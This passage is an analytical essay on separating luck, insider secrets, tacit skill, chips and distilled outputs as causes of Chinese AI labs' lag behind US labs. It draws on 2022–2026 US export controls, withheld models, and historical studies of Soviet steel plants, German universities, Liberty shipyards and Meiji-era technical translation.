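Luck matters most in pretraining, because labs have only a few large runs a year. If a lab makes two a year and one fails, it may have to wait six months for the next, so a single failure can add as much to its lag as the average gap between Chinese and American models. If each of five well-equipped labs has a one-in-five chance of producing a disappointing model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Observers will then look for a defect in that lab's staff or management, even if all five labs were equally good.

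### What an insider knows

People who leave a leading lab also take secrets with them. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the research group Redwood Research, Buck compares the information from a job at a leading AI company with a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know some months from now. Buck estimates that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead. Employees whom Buck asked informally gave a similar median answer.

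The estimate is based on examples of secrets and how long they lasted. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its progress on o1 secret for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how to balance model size against training data before DeepMind published the rule in 2022. Buck thinks there are fewer secrets of this importance now, because competition makes companies release models sooner. Insiders also learn mostly about their own company, and they don't learn everything about it.

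The 2.5-month figure has serious limits as a measure of the know-how a rival lacks. Buck asks what information helps to make AI safe and ranks new algorithms as least important, while a rival lab would probably rank them near the top. Buck is also a well-connected outsider who often talks to company staff and hears rumours, so a typical researcher in Beijing or Paris would gain more from inside access. Part of Buck's argument relies on open-weight models being close behind the leaders, but Buck concedes that distillation makes their developers' methods look more advanced than they are.

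Most importantly, a researcher could learn from a crystal ball that a method works and perhaps which settings to use, but wouldn't gain the judgement of someone who has watched a hundred runs go wrong. The estimate therefore covers codified secrets much better than tacit skill.

If the researchers who joined Meta in June 2025 had brought only information, and it was 2.5 months ahead of what outsiders knew, most of it would have been public by September. It could have brought Meta's next model forward by about 2.5 months, but it could not have given Meta a lasting advantage. Any larger or longer effect must have come from the researchers' ability, their skill, secrets that never became public, or the money Meta spent at the same time.

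### Separating ability, secrets and skill

Leading labs hire very able people, so a researcher Meta hired from OpenAI might have improved Meta's models even without having worked at OpenAI. To control for general ability, a study would compare hires from leading labs with equally able people who had never worked at one. Researchers who turned down an offer from OpenAI would make a good comparison group, because OpenAI had judged them good enough to hire.

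The difference between the two groups would still partly reflect secrets. People who left a leading lab a year before starting their new job would know few of its current secrets but keep most of their skill. Comparing them with people who moved directly would show roughly how much the secrets contributed.

Measuring team skill requires another comparison, between hiring ten people who have worked together and hiring ten equally experienced people from ten different teams. Four similar labs could each hire ten researchers and then measure how much their lag falls.

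| Ten hires | Fall in lag | Added compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Able, no experience at a leading lab | 1 month | General ability: 1 month |
| Equally able, left a leading lab a year ago | 3 months | Individual tacit skill: 2 months |
| Equally able, came directly from leading labs | 4 months | Current secrets: 1 month |
| Same, but from a single team | 6 months | Know-how shared by the team: 2 months |

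In this invented example, tacit skill accounts for four of the six months, but an analyst who saw only the last lab would attribute all six to the hires.

Meta's hiring included nearly every kind of person in the table. Wang and the evaluation staff came from a data company, so they brought ability and knowledge of data but had not trained leading models. The OpenAI researchers brought direct experience, and some of the Thinking Machines staff had left leading labs earlier and had worked together since. But they all joined Meta within about a year, so its models show only their combined effect.

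Better evidence could come from inside Meta, if the company assigned newcomers to some projects earlier than others and recorded how many training runs each project needed. But managers would probably send their best people to the most important projects, which also get the most chips. Economists have avoided this problem in other fields by studying scientists whom governments dismissed for reasons unrelated to their work. AI researchers mostly choose when to move, and they tend to choose labs that are about to spend more.

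## Restrictions on chips and model access as natural experiments

AI labs choose when to hire, buy chips or distil a rival's model, and they tend to do several at once. An external restriction can cut just one input on a known date, while the lab's staff and their tacit skill stay the same. If that input is chips, any unusual growth in the lab's lag shows how much the lost chips had been helping that team.

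The accounting formula for the backward-looking lag had to use an assumed value for that number. Under the formula, losing a quarter of its training compute sets a lab back 12 × ln(1 / 0.75) / ln 12 = 1.4 months if the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and 0.9 months if it grows 50-fold. If a real lab fell back three months after such a loss, chips would matter at least twice as much as the formula implies, so a chip shortage would explain more of the lab's lag and tacit skill would explain less.

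### The chip controls and the measured lag

The first US controls on advanced AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules. The bureau tightened the controls in late 2023 and again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2026 it loosened them with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but limited how many chips of each type may go to China.

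| Date | Change | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Ban on selling Nvidia's A100 and similar chips to China | None |
| 17 November 2023 | Licence requirement for firms with headquarters in China | None |
| 2 December 2024 | Further controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| April 2025 | Ban on exporting Nvidia's H20 to China | None |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chips instead of a presumption of denial | At most half of US sales of each product |
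| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement for overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms | Applies above roughly 750 H100 chips |

The earlier rules limited how powerful an exported chip could be, and nobody outside the companies knows how many chips Chinese labs would otherwise have bought. Analysts therefore know the date of each restriction but usually can't tell how much it reduced the labs' access to chips.

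The measured lag of Chinese labs did not consistently grow when the controls tightened or shrink when they loosened. The 2022 controls have no useful baseline, because they came five months before GPT-4 and Epoch AI's record of Chinese lags starts in 2023. On SCSP's chart, the US lead shrank after the bureau tightened the rules in late 2023, then grew during 2025 after two more rounds of restrictions. Read as cause and effect, this would mean that tighter controls helped Chinese labs in 2024 and hurt them in 2025. The lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models was about a month longer in early 2026 than in October 2025, although the controls had loosened in January.

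This record is confusing partly because a control stops new deliveries but leaves a lab with the chips it already has. Suppose a rival's training compute stopped growing while the leader's continued to grow fivefold a year. After 12 months, the rival's lag would be 7.8 months longer at *g* = 12, or 4.9 months longer at *g* = 50. The lag would take three to five months to grow by two months, which is about the width of the uncertainty interval around Kimi K3's score. Training a new model after the cut-off would add perhaps three months. Even a complete cut-off would therefore take six to eight months to show up clearly in the scores. The ban on H20 exports came only four months after the December 2024 controls, before their effect could have been clear.

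### How labs kept getting chips

None of the controls cut off access completely. *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips* summarises Financial Times reporting that rumours of the 2022 controls gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips before the ban. Afterwards they bought chips through subsidiaries and used others through cloud services.

Banned chips also reached China. In 2024, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. If the ban had made A100s scarce, the Chinese price should have been higher. However, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) reported that Chinese firms were limiting their customers' use of AI because they lacked chips. The two reports may both be right, because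 the A100 was four years old by then, and a market can have plenty of old servers for small customers while its largest companies cannot get enough new chips for their models.

Renting chips abroad became the most important way round the controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* explains that a Chinese company could legally lease computing from a foreign-owned data centre outside China. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that by November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia on the same H20 chips that the United States had banned from China in April. For these companies, the ban mainly changed where the chips were. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that chip sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms need a licence, according to *BIS confirms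 advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), but a lab that rents chips does not have to own any.

Labs also responded by using chips more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter US controls to a faster rollout of Chinese chips and to the spread of models that need less computing. A lab that rewrites its software for unfamiliar chips also gains know-how, so its skill doesn't stay fixed.

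Because of these substitutes, a restriction can add little to a lab's lag even if chips have a large effect on it. If a lab replaces most of what it loses and ends up with 10% less computing, the formula predicts only half a month of extra lag at *g* = 12, even if a shortage of chips explains the lab's entire gap to the leader. Measuring the effect of chips requires knowing how much computing each lab actually lost, and labs do not publish this.

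Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. People close to Moonshot and Z.ai, two other Chinese labs, gave similar accounts in November 2026 and named blocked access to American models as a second obstacle. These statements are useful evidence that chips matter, but weak evidence about tacit skill. Founders are more comfortable blaming Washington for a late model than blaming their own staff. They can also see when chips don't arrive, but cannot easily see that they lack know-how nobody at the company has ever had.

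### The rule of 19 November 2026

Kimi K3 drew the US government's attention to rented chips. Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the model's development, according to The Information, as cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August the Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad.

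The resulting rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. An existing data centre also needs a licence if it starts providing such services later. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies that meet reporting conditions.

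*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for arithmetic precision. KIberblick puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

A cluster of 750 H100s could perform roughly 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, assuming each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take this cluster about five months. It estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, which would take almost seven years. A lab that stayed under the limit could therefore still repeat DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, but could not train a model near today's frontier.

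The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A lab may therefore be able to rent smaller clusters at unconnected sites, which would be enough for many small experiments but not for one huge training run. If so, the rule cuts training compute more than experiment compute, and the lab's researchers can keep learning from small experiments while its largest models fall behind.

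The shock is also less sudden than it looks from the rule's start date. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

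### Late models from Z.ai and Moonshot

American labs were making distillation harder at about the same time. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by the 26th, according to a Reuters story published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

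The timing helps a little in separating the two causes of this delay. Z.ai was behind schedule within days of the rule taking effect, when existing data centres still had months to get licences, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the slip from November to December. Any further slip into 2027 could come from either cause.

The source said "partly", so tacit skill could also have played a part. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Training at a new scale often causes new problems, and a team that has never trained a model of that size has to work through them. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2–3 trillion parameters. If that is right, the company got more out of a smaller model while its larger one was late.

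Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes Moonshot as especially exposed to the rule because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. Z.ai, by contrast, has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company said this could grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027.

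A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if the lag at release stays the same. Because the backward-looking lag keeps growing between releases, its average over a cycle equals the lag at release plus half the interval. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2.1 months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot matched that with every major release, its average lag would be 5.1 months with a six-month cycle and 8.1 months with a 12-month cycle. But Moonshot also releases smaller updates between major ones, as it did with K3.1 Pro, so the longer cycle would probably add less than three months.

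The safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, according to one of Reuters' sources, and it has started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A comparison of Moonshot's lag before and after November therefore couldn't separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing its preferred teacher models. The safeguards also have no clear starting date, because labs introduce and improve them without announcing each change.

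### Comparing labs with different exposure

Economists often handle problems like this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much outcomes changed in places a policy affected strongly and in places it barely affected. Here the analyst would measure what share of each lab's computing came from overseas rentals, and what share of its training data came from American models, before the restrictions. The four labs in this invented example cover every combination of high and low shares.

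| Lab | Overseas chips | American outputs | Lag before | Lag after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few | Few | 7 months | 8 months | +1 |
| B | Many | Few | 6 months | 10 months | +4 |
| C | Few | Many | 5 months | 8 months | +3 |
| D | Many | Many | 4 months | 11 months | +7 |

Lab A depended on neither input, so its extra month comes from something that affected every lab, such as faster progress by the leader. Subtracting that month from the other labs' changes leaves three months for lab B's loss of chips and two months for lab C's loss of outputs. Lab D lost six months more than lab A. Five of those months are the sum of the two separate losses, and the sixth is the added effect of losing both inputs together. An analyst who looked only at lab D might have attributed all seven months to the chip rule.

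As a regression, the design is

change in lag = *a* + *b* × chips + *c* × outputs + *d* × chips × outputs + error

where "chips" and "outputs" are each lab's dependence before the restrictions. The example has *a* = 1, *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1.

Lab D was three months closer to the leader than lab A before the restrictions and three months further away afterwards. Its earlier lead over lab A therefore depended on outside inputs and wasn't good evidence that its staff were more skilled. The new lag isn't a pure measure of skill either, because lab D now also has a larger chip shortage.

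The real labs do not fit neatly into the four boxes. Anthropic's latest count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude, from September, is about seven times its February count.

| Lab | Overseas chips | Use of American outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents abroad to train | Over 23 million Claude exchanges |
| Alibaba | Trains in Southeast Asia | Over 28.8 million Claude exchanges in about six weeks |
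| ByteDance | Trains in Southeast Asia | No public count |
| Z.ai | Has its own data centre with Chinese chips | Accused of distillation; no public count |
| MiniMax | No public figure | Over 13 million Claude exchanges |
| DeepSeek | No public figure | Over 150,000 Claude exchanges |

The exchange counts are accusations, and they are a poor measure of how valuable the outputs were. Moonshot and Alibaba seem to depend heavily on both inputs. If the two kinds of dependence are correlated, their effects are harder to separate in the regression. A correlation of 0.8 makes the standard errors of *b* and *c* about 1.7 times as large as they would be with no correlation.

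The sample of six labs is also very small. Even if the three heavily exposed labs had the three largest increases in lag, that pattern would arise by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. With four labs and two exposed, the probability is one in six. More models from each lab would make the estimate of its lag more precise but would not change these probabilities. The regression estimates four coefficients from six changes in lag, which leaves little data for checking whether the model fits.

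### What the design has to assume

The central assumption is that, without the restrictions, every lab's lag would have changed by the same amount. The trends in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggest this is not quite true. Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year in July, Z.ai 16.2 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, the backward-looking lag behind Anthropic grows by 4.2 months a year for Z.ai and 5.4 months for Moonshot. Moonshot's lag would therefore grow by 1.2 months a year more than Z.ai's even without a new rule, and the simple comparison would attribute that difference to the rule. An analyst can subtract each lab's earlier trend, but those trends are estimated from only a handful of models.

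The natural experiment also requires that labs did not react before the rule took effect. But the bureau's review was public by August, and on 6 November *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. According to CNBC, as cited in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026), it wanted at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, about 24 times what the rule now allows without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot mainly wanted them for serving customers, though it also asked about training clusters. Serving customers on new chips can free a lab's existing chips for training. If Moonshot finished some training early this way, its lag just before the rule was shorter than usual, and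 the increase afterwards will look too large.

Finally, the rule must not affect the comparison labs. Moonshot plans to approach the Chinese chipmakers that already supply Z.ai. If supplies are limited, Z.ai could lose computing power because of a rule that barely applies to it directly, and the difference between the two labs would then understate the rule's effect. Chinese labs also learn from each other's open models, so a late Kimi K4 could slow several of them.

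Changes in the rental market might show how much computing moved. The Business Times reported in late November that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. This 7% fall in a month would fit a withdrawal by Chinese customers, but it could have many other causes.

Comparing different model abilities within each lab could partly make up for the small number of labs. Anthropic says Chinese labs used Claude mostly for coding and agent tasks, while factual knowledge depends mainly on pretraining, which needs many chips. If the safeguards caused most of a lab's slowdown, its models should fall behind on agent tasks but keep pace on factual knowledge. If the chip rule caused most of it, factual knowledge should suffer too. This comparison works even for a single lab,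 because the lab's general skill and management affect both sets of scores. The comparison fails if the lab moves its remaining chips from one kind of training to the other, as a sensible lab might.

### Models that the leader does not sell

When a leading lab withholds a model, rivals cannot train on its outputs, but their access to chips is unchanged. A withheld model is therefore a cleaner test of distillation than anything that happened in November. If rivals match withheld models as quickly as models on public sale, outputs from the newest model cannot be helping them much to keep up. They must be relying mainly on their own skill, data and chips, and on outputs from older models.

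The main case so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use from 7 April 2026. In the July essay's forecasts, Moonshot and Z.ai take 8.6 and 8.8 months to match it, which is three or four months longer than Kimi K3's lag behind public models on the ECI. At first sight, withholding the model seems to explain the difference.

The longer figures are forecasts from each lab's past rate of progress, so drawing that conclusion from them would be a mistake. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points below Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. At 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would need 4.8 months to close that gap, and the calculation is the same whether or not anyone can distil Mythos. The forecast is more useful as a baseline for when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview if it carried on as before. The central date is 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November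 to 22 February. If Moonshot gets there much later, the lack of Mythos outputs to train on may have slowed it down.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have matched Mythos Preview. In October it scored higher on the main Artificial Analysis index than Claude Fable 5.1, whose ECI is five points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. By that measure, Moonshot had passed Mythos Preview by 23 October, 6.5 months after Anthropic announced it and 15 days before the forecast interval began, which suggests no delay. But the forecast was for the ECI, and Kimi K3 was over three months further behind on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. If the same holds for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot will match Mythos Preview on the ECI in late January or February. That is near the end of the interval and suggests a possible delay of a month or two.

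Release dates distort any direct comparison between withheld and public models. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed the publicly sold Fable 5.1 after 52 days and the withheld Mythos Preview after 199. Because a single Kimi release determined both numbers, the difference is not strong evidence that withholding works. Kimi K3 had come out 100 days after the Mythos announcement but fell short of Mythos, so Moonshot caught up only with a later model. A fair comparison would need many rival releases, or scores for unreleased versions of the rival's models at regular dates.

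Anthropic also withheld these abilities only briefly. Fable 5, a similar model, was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July. Rivals therefore lacked outputs from a Mythos-level model for about 12 weeks. Moonshot then had almost four months to collect them before it launched K3.1 Pro.

Less than six months after Mythos was announced, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed a similar ability to build working cyberattacks. That is within the usual lag AISI had measured for such skills, so withholding Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have delayed this skill much. Attack code may be an easy case, though, because a computer can check whether an attack works. A lab can therefore train the skill by trial and error, with less help from a teacher model.

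Labs' choice of which models to withhold isn't random either, because they hold back the strongest ones, which may also be the largest. The July essay repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. A rival with few chips would take a long time to match such a model even with unlimited access to its outputs. To correct for this, an analyst would have to compare withheld and public models that were equally far ahead of the rival when they appeared.

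### Anthropic's pause

Another natural experiment with withheld models began on 30 November 2026. In an essay on slowing down AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirmed on 3 December that the current models remained available, so rivals can still try to distil Claude Fable 5.2 but nothing newer. If the pause lasts many months, rivals will go without outputs from Anthropic's newest models for much longer than the 12 weeks in the spring.

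Anthropic also slowed its own development at the same time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. Rojas adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier teams to projects that include alignment. A slower leader shortens a rival's lag, while losing access to the leader's outputs lengthens it. The two effects could cancel out, which would make the outputs wrongly appear worthless.

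Unreleased models have few independent test scores. If analysts measure the lag from public releases alone, Chinese labs will appear to catch up with Anthropic during the pause, even if Anthropic's unreleased models are moving further ahead. To measure the true lag, analysts would need Anthropic to publish scores and completion dates for those models.

The pause doesn't apply to OpenAI or Google, so a rival that loses access to Anthropic's newest model can turn to theirs, as Moonshot has already turned to Google and Meta. The timing is also awkward because Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, and data centres that serve Chinese labs need their licences by 17 February. Unless Anthropic ends the pause before then, Moonshot could lose its overseas chips while waiting for Anthropic's next model.

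## Studies of older industries that separated equipment from know-how

The restrictions of late 2026 threatened some Chinese AI labs with the loss of chips and American models at almost the same time, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. Chinese steelmakers suffered a similar double loss in July 1960, when the Soviet Union suddenly stopped sending machinery and called its experts home. By then, some steel plants had received both the machines and the training, some only the machines, and some neither, so economists can compare them.

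### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed 304 Chinese steel plants for four decades. The plants belonged to the "156 Projects", industrial sites that China built with Soviet help in the 1950s at a cost of about 46% of its 1949 GDP. Planners designed each plant as a copy of a particular Soviet one and promised it modern machinery with blueprints, as well as about three years of teaching by Soviet experts for its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

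Almost all the Soviet machines and training arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants used old Chinese equipment while they waited. By the time the Soviet Union pulled out, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

Luck played a large part in which Chinese steel plants received Soviet equipment and training. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all waiting for copies of the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and the Soviet Union never replaced it. Soviet experts arrived in 1958 and trained the workers in Baotou, but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. The steel historian Gardner Clark, who visited in the early 1960s, found Baotou making high-quality steel. Tangshan had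 the same modern furnaces, but its workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and produced an enormous amount of scrap.

Giorcelli and Li estimated

ln(output) = plant effect + year effect + β_τ × machines + γ_τ × training + error

where τ is the number of years since a plant received its transfer, or should have. β_τ is the advantage of a plant with machines over one with neither, and γ_τ is the further advantage of a plant that also had training.

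Machines alone brought no clear gain for two years, probably because workers had trouble operating them. The gain peaked at 12% after seven years and had disappeared after 20. Training added 7.9% after two years, 19.1% after 20 and 48.7% after 40.

The machines' advantage faded because the Soviet furnaces were obsolete by the late 1960s. Plants with training replaced them with newer casting furnaces and adopted a new oxygen process, at a time when China had little contact with foreign industry. Part of the Soviet training had encouraged plants to set up their own research labs. The training also improved everyday work. By sampling the hot metal systematically, workers could learn its composition in two minutes instead of 50, soon enough to correct a bad batch. Know-how therefore helped plants get more out of their current machines and move on to the next ones. An AI lab that matches the leader's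 last model may lack the know-how to move on to the next one, and you couldn't tell this from its score.

The comparison is unusually fair because the three groups had similar output, productivity and staff before the transfers, and were on similar trends. Officials could not easily send machines to the most promising plants, since Soviet factories had made the machines for particular sites. The government also let the groups keep similar shares of their profits and gave no group extra materials.

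Even so, the 48.7% does not measure tacit skill, because the Soviet experts taught mathematics, physics, chemistry and quality control, much of which is in textbooks. The plants without training did have blueprints, so the study shows that machines and some documents were not enough, but the missing knowledge may still have been possible to write down.

The study also has no plants with training but no machines. It can therefore estimate what know-how is worth to a plant with good equipment, but not to one without it. A Shapley decomposition needs both figures, so even this study cannot divide the total gain between know-how and equipment.

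The data come from a command economy in which managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li argue that the reports they used were fairly reliable, because others in the industry checked them and customers could compare them with deliveries. The finding that the machines' effect faded is the less secure of the two main ones. Their early abstract described the effects of Soviet technology as "large and persistent", with know-how adding to them. Giorcelli and Li report in both versions that training helped, but only in the later one that the benefit of machines alone wore off.

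A similar study of AI would need a group of comparable labs with equal chips, data and documents. Staff from the leading lab would visit some of them to train people, until an outside event stopped the visits. Researchers would then record each lab's computing every month and the date it reached certain scores. Microsoft resembles a plant with machines and blueprints, but it is only one company.

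AI also changes much faster than steel. Soviet furnaces stayed useful for about a decade, while the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year. A lab that received a cluster equal to the leader's, and nothing afterwards, would have 4% of the leader's compute two years later. It would fall behind even with excellent staff, so the study would have to keep the labs' chips equal or cover only their first one or two models.

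Know-how would also spread between the labs. Chinese steel plants needed their few Soviet-trained engineers and rarely let them leave, but AI researchers change employers often and read each other's papers. Labs that received no visits would soon learn some of what the visitors had taught elsewhere, so comparing them with the visited labs would understate the value of the training.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

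The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities from 1933, and bombing destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these separate losses to compare what people and physical capital contribute to research.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies). Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Only the loss of scientists still affected output in the long run, and losing star scientists was especially harmful.

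The buildings may have mattered less in the long run only because universities could replace them. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that Waldinger's result fits generic equipment that anyone can buy. They studied explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less research, and the effect persisted.

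AI chips are more like ordinary buildings for some labs and more like specialised equipment for others. An American lab that loses a data centre can rent the same chips elsewhere, so it should recover fairly soon. A Chinese lab under export controls may be unable to replace lost chips for years. Evidence from American labs could therefore understate how much chips matter to Chinese labs.

A study repeating Waldinger's comparison would need some labs to lose staff and others to lose chips for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as a change in visa rules or a fire in a data centre. If training compute grows 12-fold a year, losing 10% of it sets a lab back by about half a month. If people mattered four times as much, as they did in German science, losing 10% of the researchers would set it back by about two months. The study would also need data on what those researchers had been working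 on and when the lab finished each later model.

As with Meta's recruits, the result would measure the value of people, which includes more than tacit skill. The long-run effect also depends on how well a department can fill its empty posts. A rich AI lab may recover much better than a German physics department did, because it can hire replacements within months and keeps the code and experimental results of those who leave.

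University departments also differ from AI labs in what they produce, which weakens the comparison. A department produces many separate papers, so losing one author need not stop work on the other papers. A whole team builds a large AI model, so one departure might delay the entire project or have no effect on its schedule, depending on whether anyone else can do that person's job.

### Learning in the Liberty shipyards

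During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. The labour needed for each ship fell quickly, and economists came to treat this as a classic example of learning by doing. The usual formula is

hours for ship *N* = hours for the first ship × *N*^(−*b*)

The hours per ship fall by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*) each time the number of ships built doubles. Because the design stayed the same, *b* seemed to measure growing skill.

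Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records from the National Archives to collect new data on the shipyards' investment and the quality of their ships. Including the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning. Part of the measured productivity gain also came from building worse ships.

Suppose a shipyard's 16th ship takes half as many hours to build as its first. The number of ships built has doubled four times, so the yard seems to save 16% of its hours with each doubling. If records then show that the yard also added new cranes and welded less carefully, some of that saving may have come from those changes rather than from know-how.

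| Cause | Hours multiplied by | Share of the fall (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| New cranes | 0.75 | 42% |
| Less careful welding | 0.90 | 15% |
| Experience | 0.74 | 43% |
| All three | 0.50 | 100% |

Each doubling of experience by itself saves only 7%. The workers did learn, but an analyst without the extra records would have estimated their learning rate at more than twice the true figure.

The Liberty ships are the best warning against treating the unexplained part of a gap between AI labs as skill. Accounting for missing records changed the estimate of how much experience mattered, even though the many copies of one design had seemed ideal for measuring it. For AI labs, the missing records are those of experiments, purchased data and distillation. A model that its developer has tuned to public tests is like a badly welded ship, because it counts as a success until someone tests it under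 new conditions.

To apply Thompson's check to a lab, an analyst would list its large training runs in order and calculate how much compute each needed to reach a fixed score on a private test. The analyst would then subtract the effects of new data, experiments, teacher models and methods published elsewhere. Any remaining improvement could be due to experience.

However, labs don't build the same model over and over. At two large runs a year, a lab would take seven and a half years to get from its first to its 16th, and by then its chips, methods and most of its staff would have changed. Labs do smaller runs much more often, but a team can become very good at those and still struggle with a large one.

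The shipyards also provide evidence about what happens when an organisation stops practising or loses workers. Earlier researchers had concluded that the yards lost much of what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data and found a much smaller loss, possibly none.

Shipbuilding differed from the work of the German science departments, which may explain why the damage to those departments lasted. A new welder joined a yard where others already did the same job, while a physicist might have been the only person able to pursue a particular line of research. At an AI lab, repeating an established training recipe is closer to shipbuilding, and finding the next method is closer to physics. If that is right, a lab that loses good researchers could keep training respectable models and fall behind only when it needs a new idea. OpenAI's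 continued success after Meta hired some of its staff fits this explanation, though it fits others too.

### Writing technical knowledge down in Japanese

Late 19th-century Japan provides a test of how much codified knowledge matters. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that 84% of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Libraries held just 71 technical books in Arabic. There were few in Japanese either, and the language at first lacked the words to translate foreign ones.

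The government set out to change this. Its translators combined familiar Chinese characters into new words, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for the telegraph, and it supported dictionaries so that everyone would use the same terms. At least 74% of the technical translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify worked for the government. Between 1880 and 1890, the number of Japanese technical books in the national library rose from 706 to 2,823.

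If books made the difference, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest. Juhász and colleagues measured this potential by comparing the words in each industry's English-language manuals with those in British patents from 1780 to 1852:

relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

P is a list of how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, and M is the same for the manuals. Both give less weight to terms that are common everywhere. The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, and lead scored about 0.007. The measure doesn't depend on which books Japan chose to translate, which matters because translators might have favoured industries that were already doing well.

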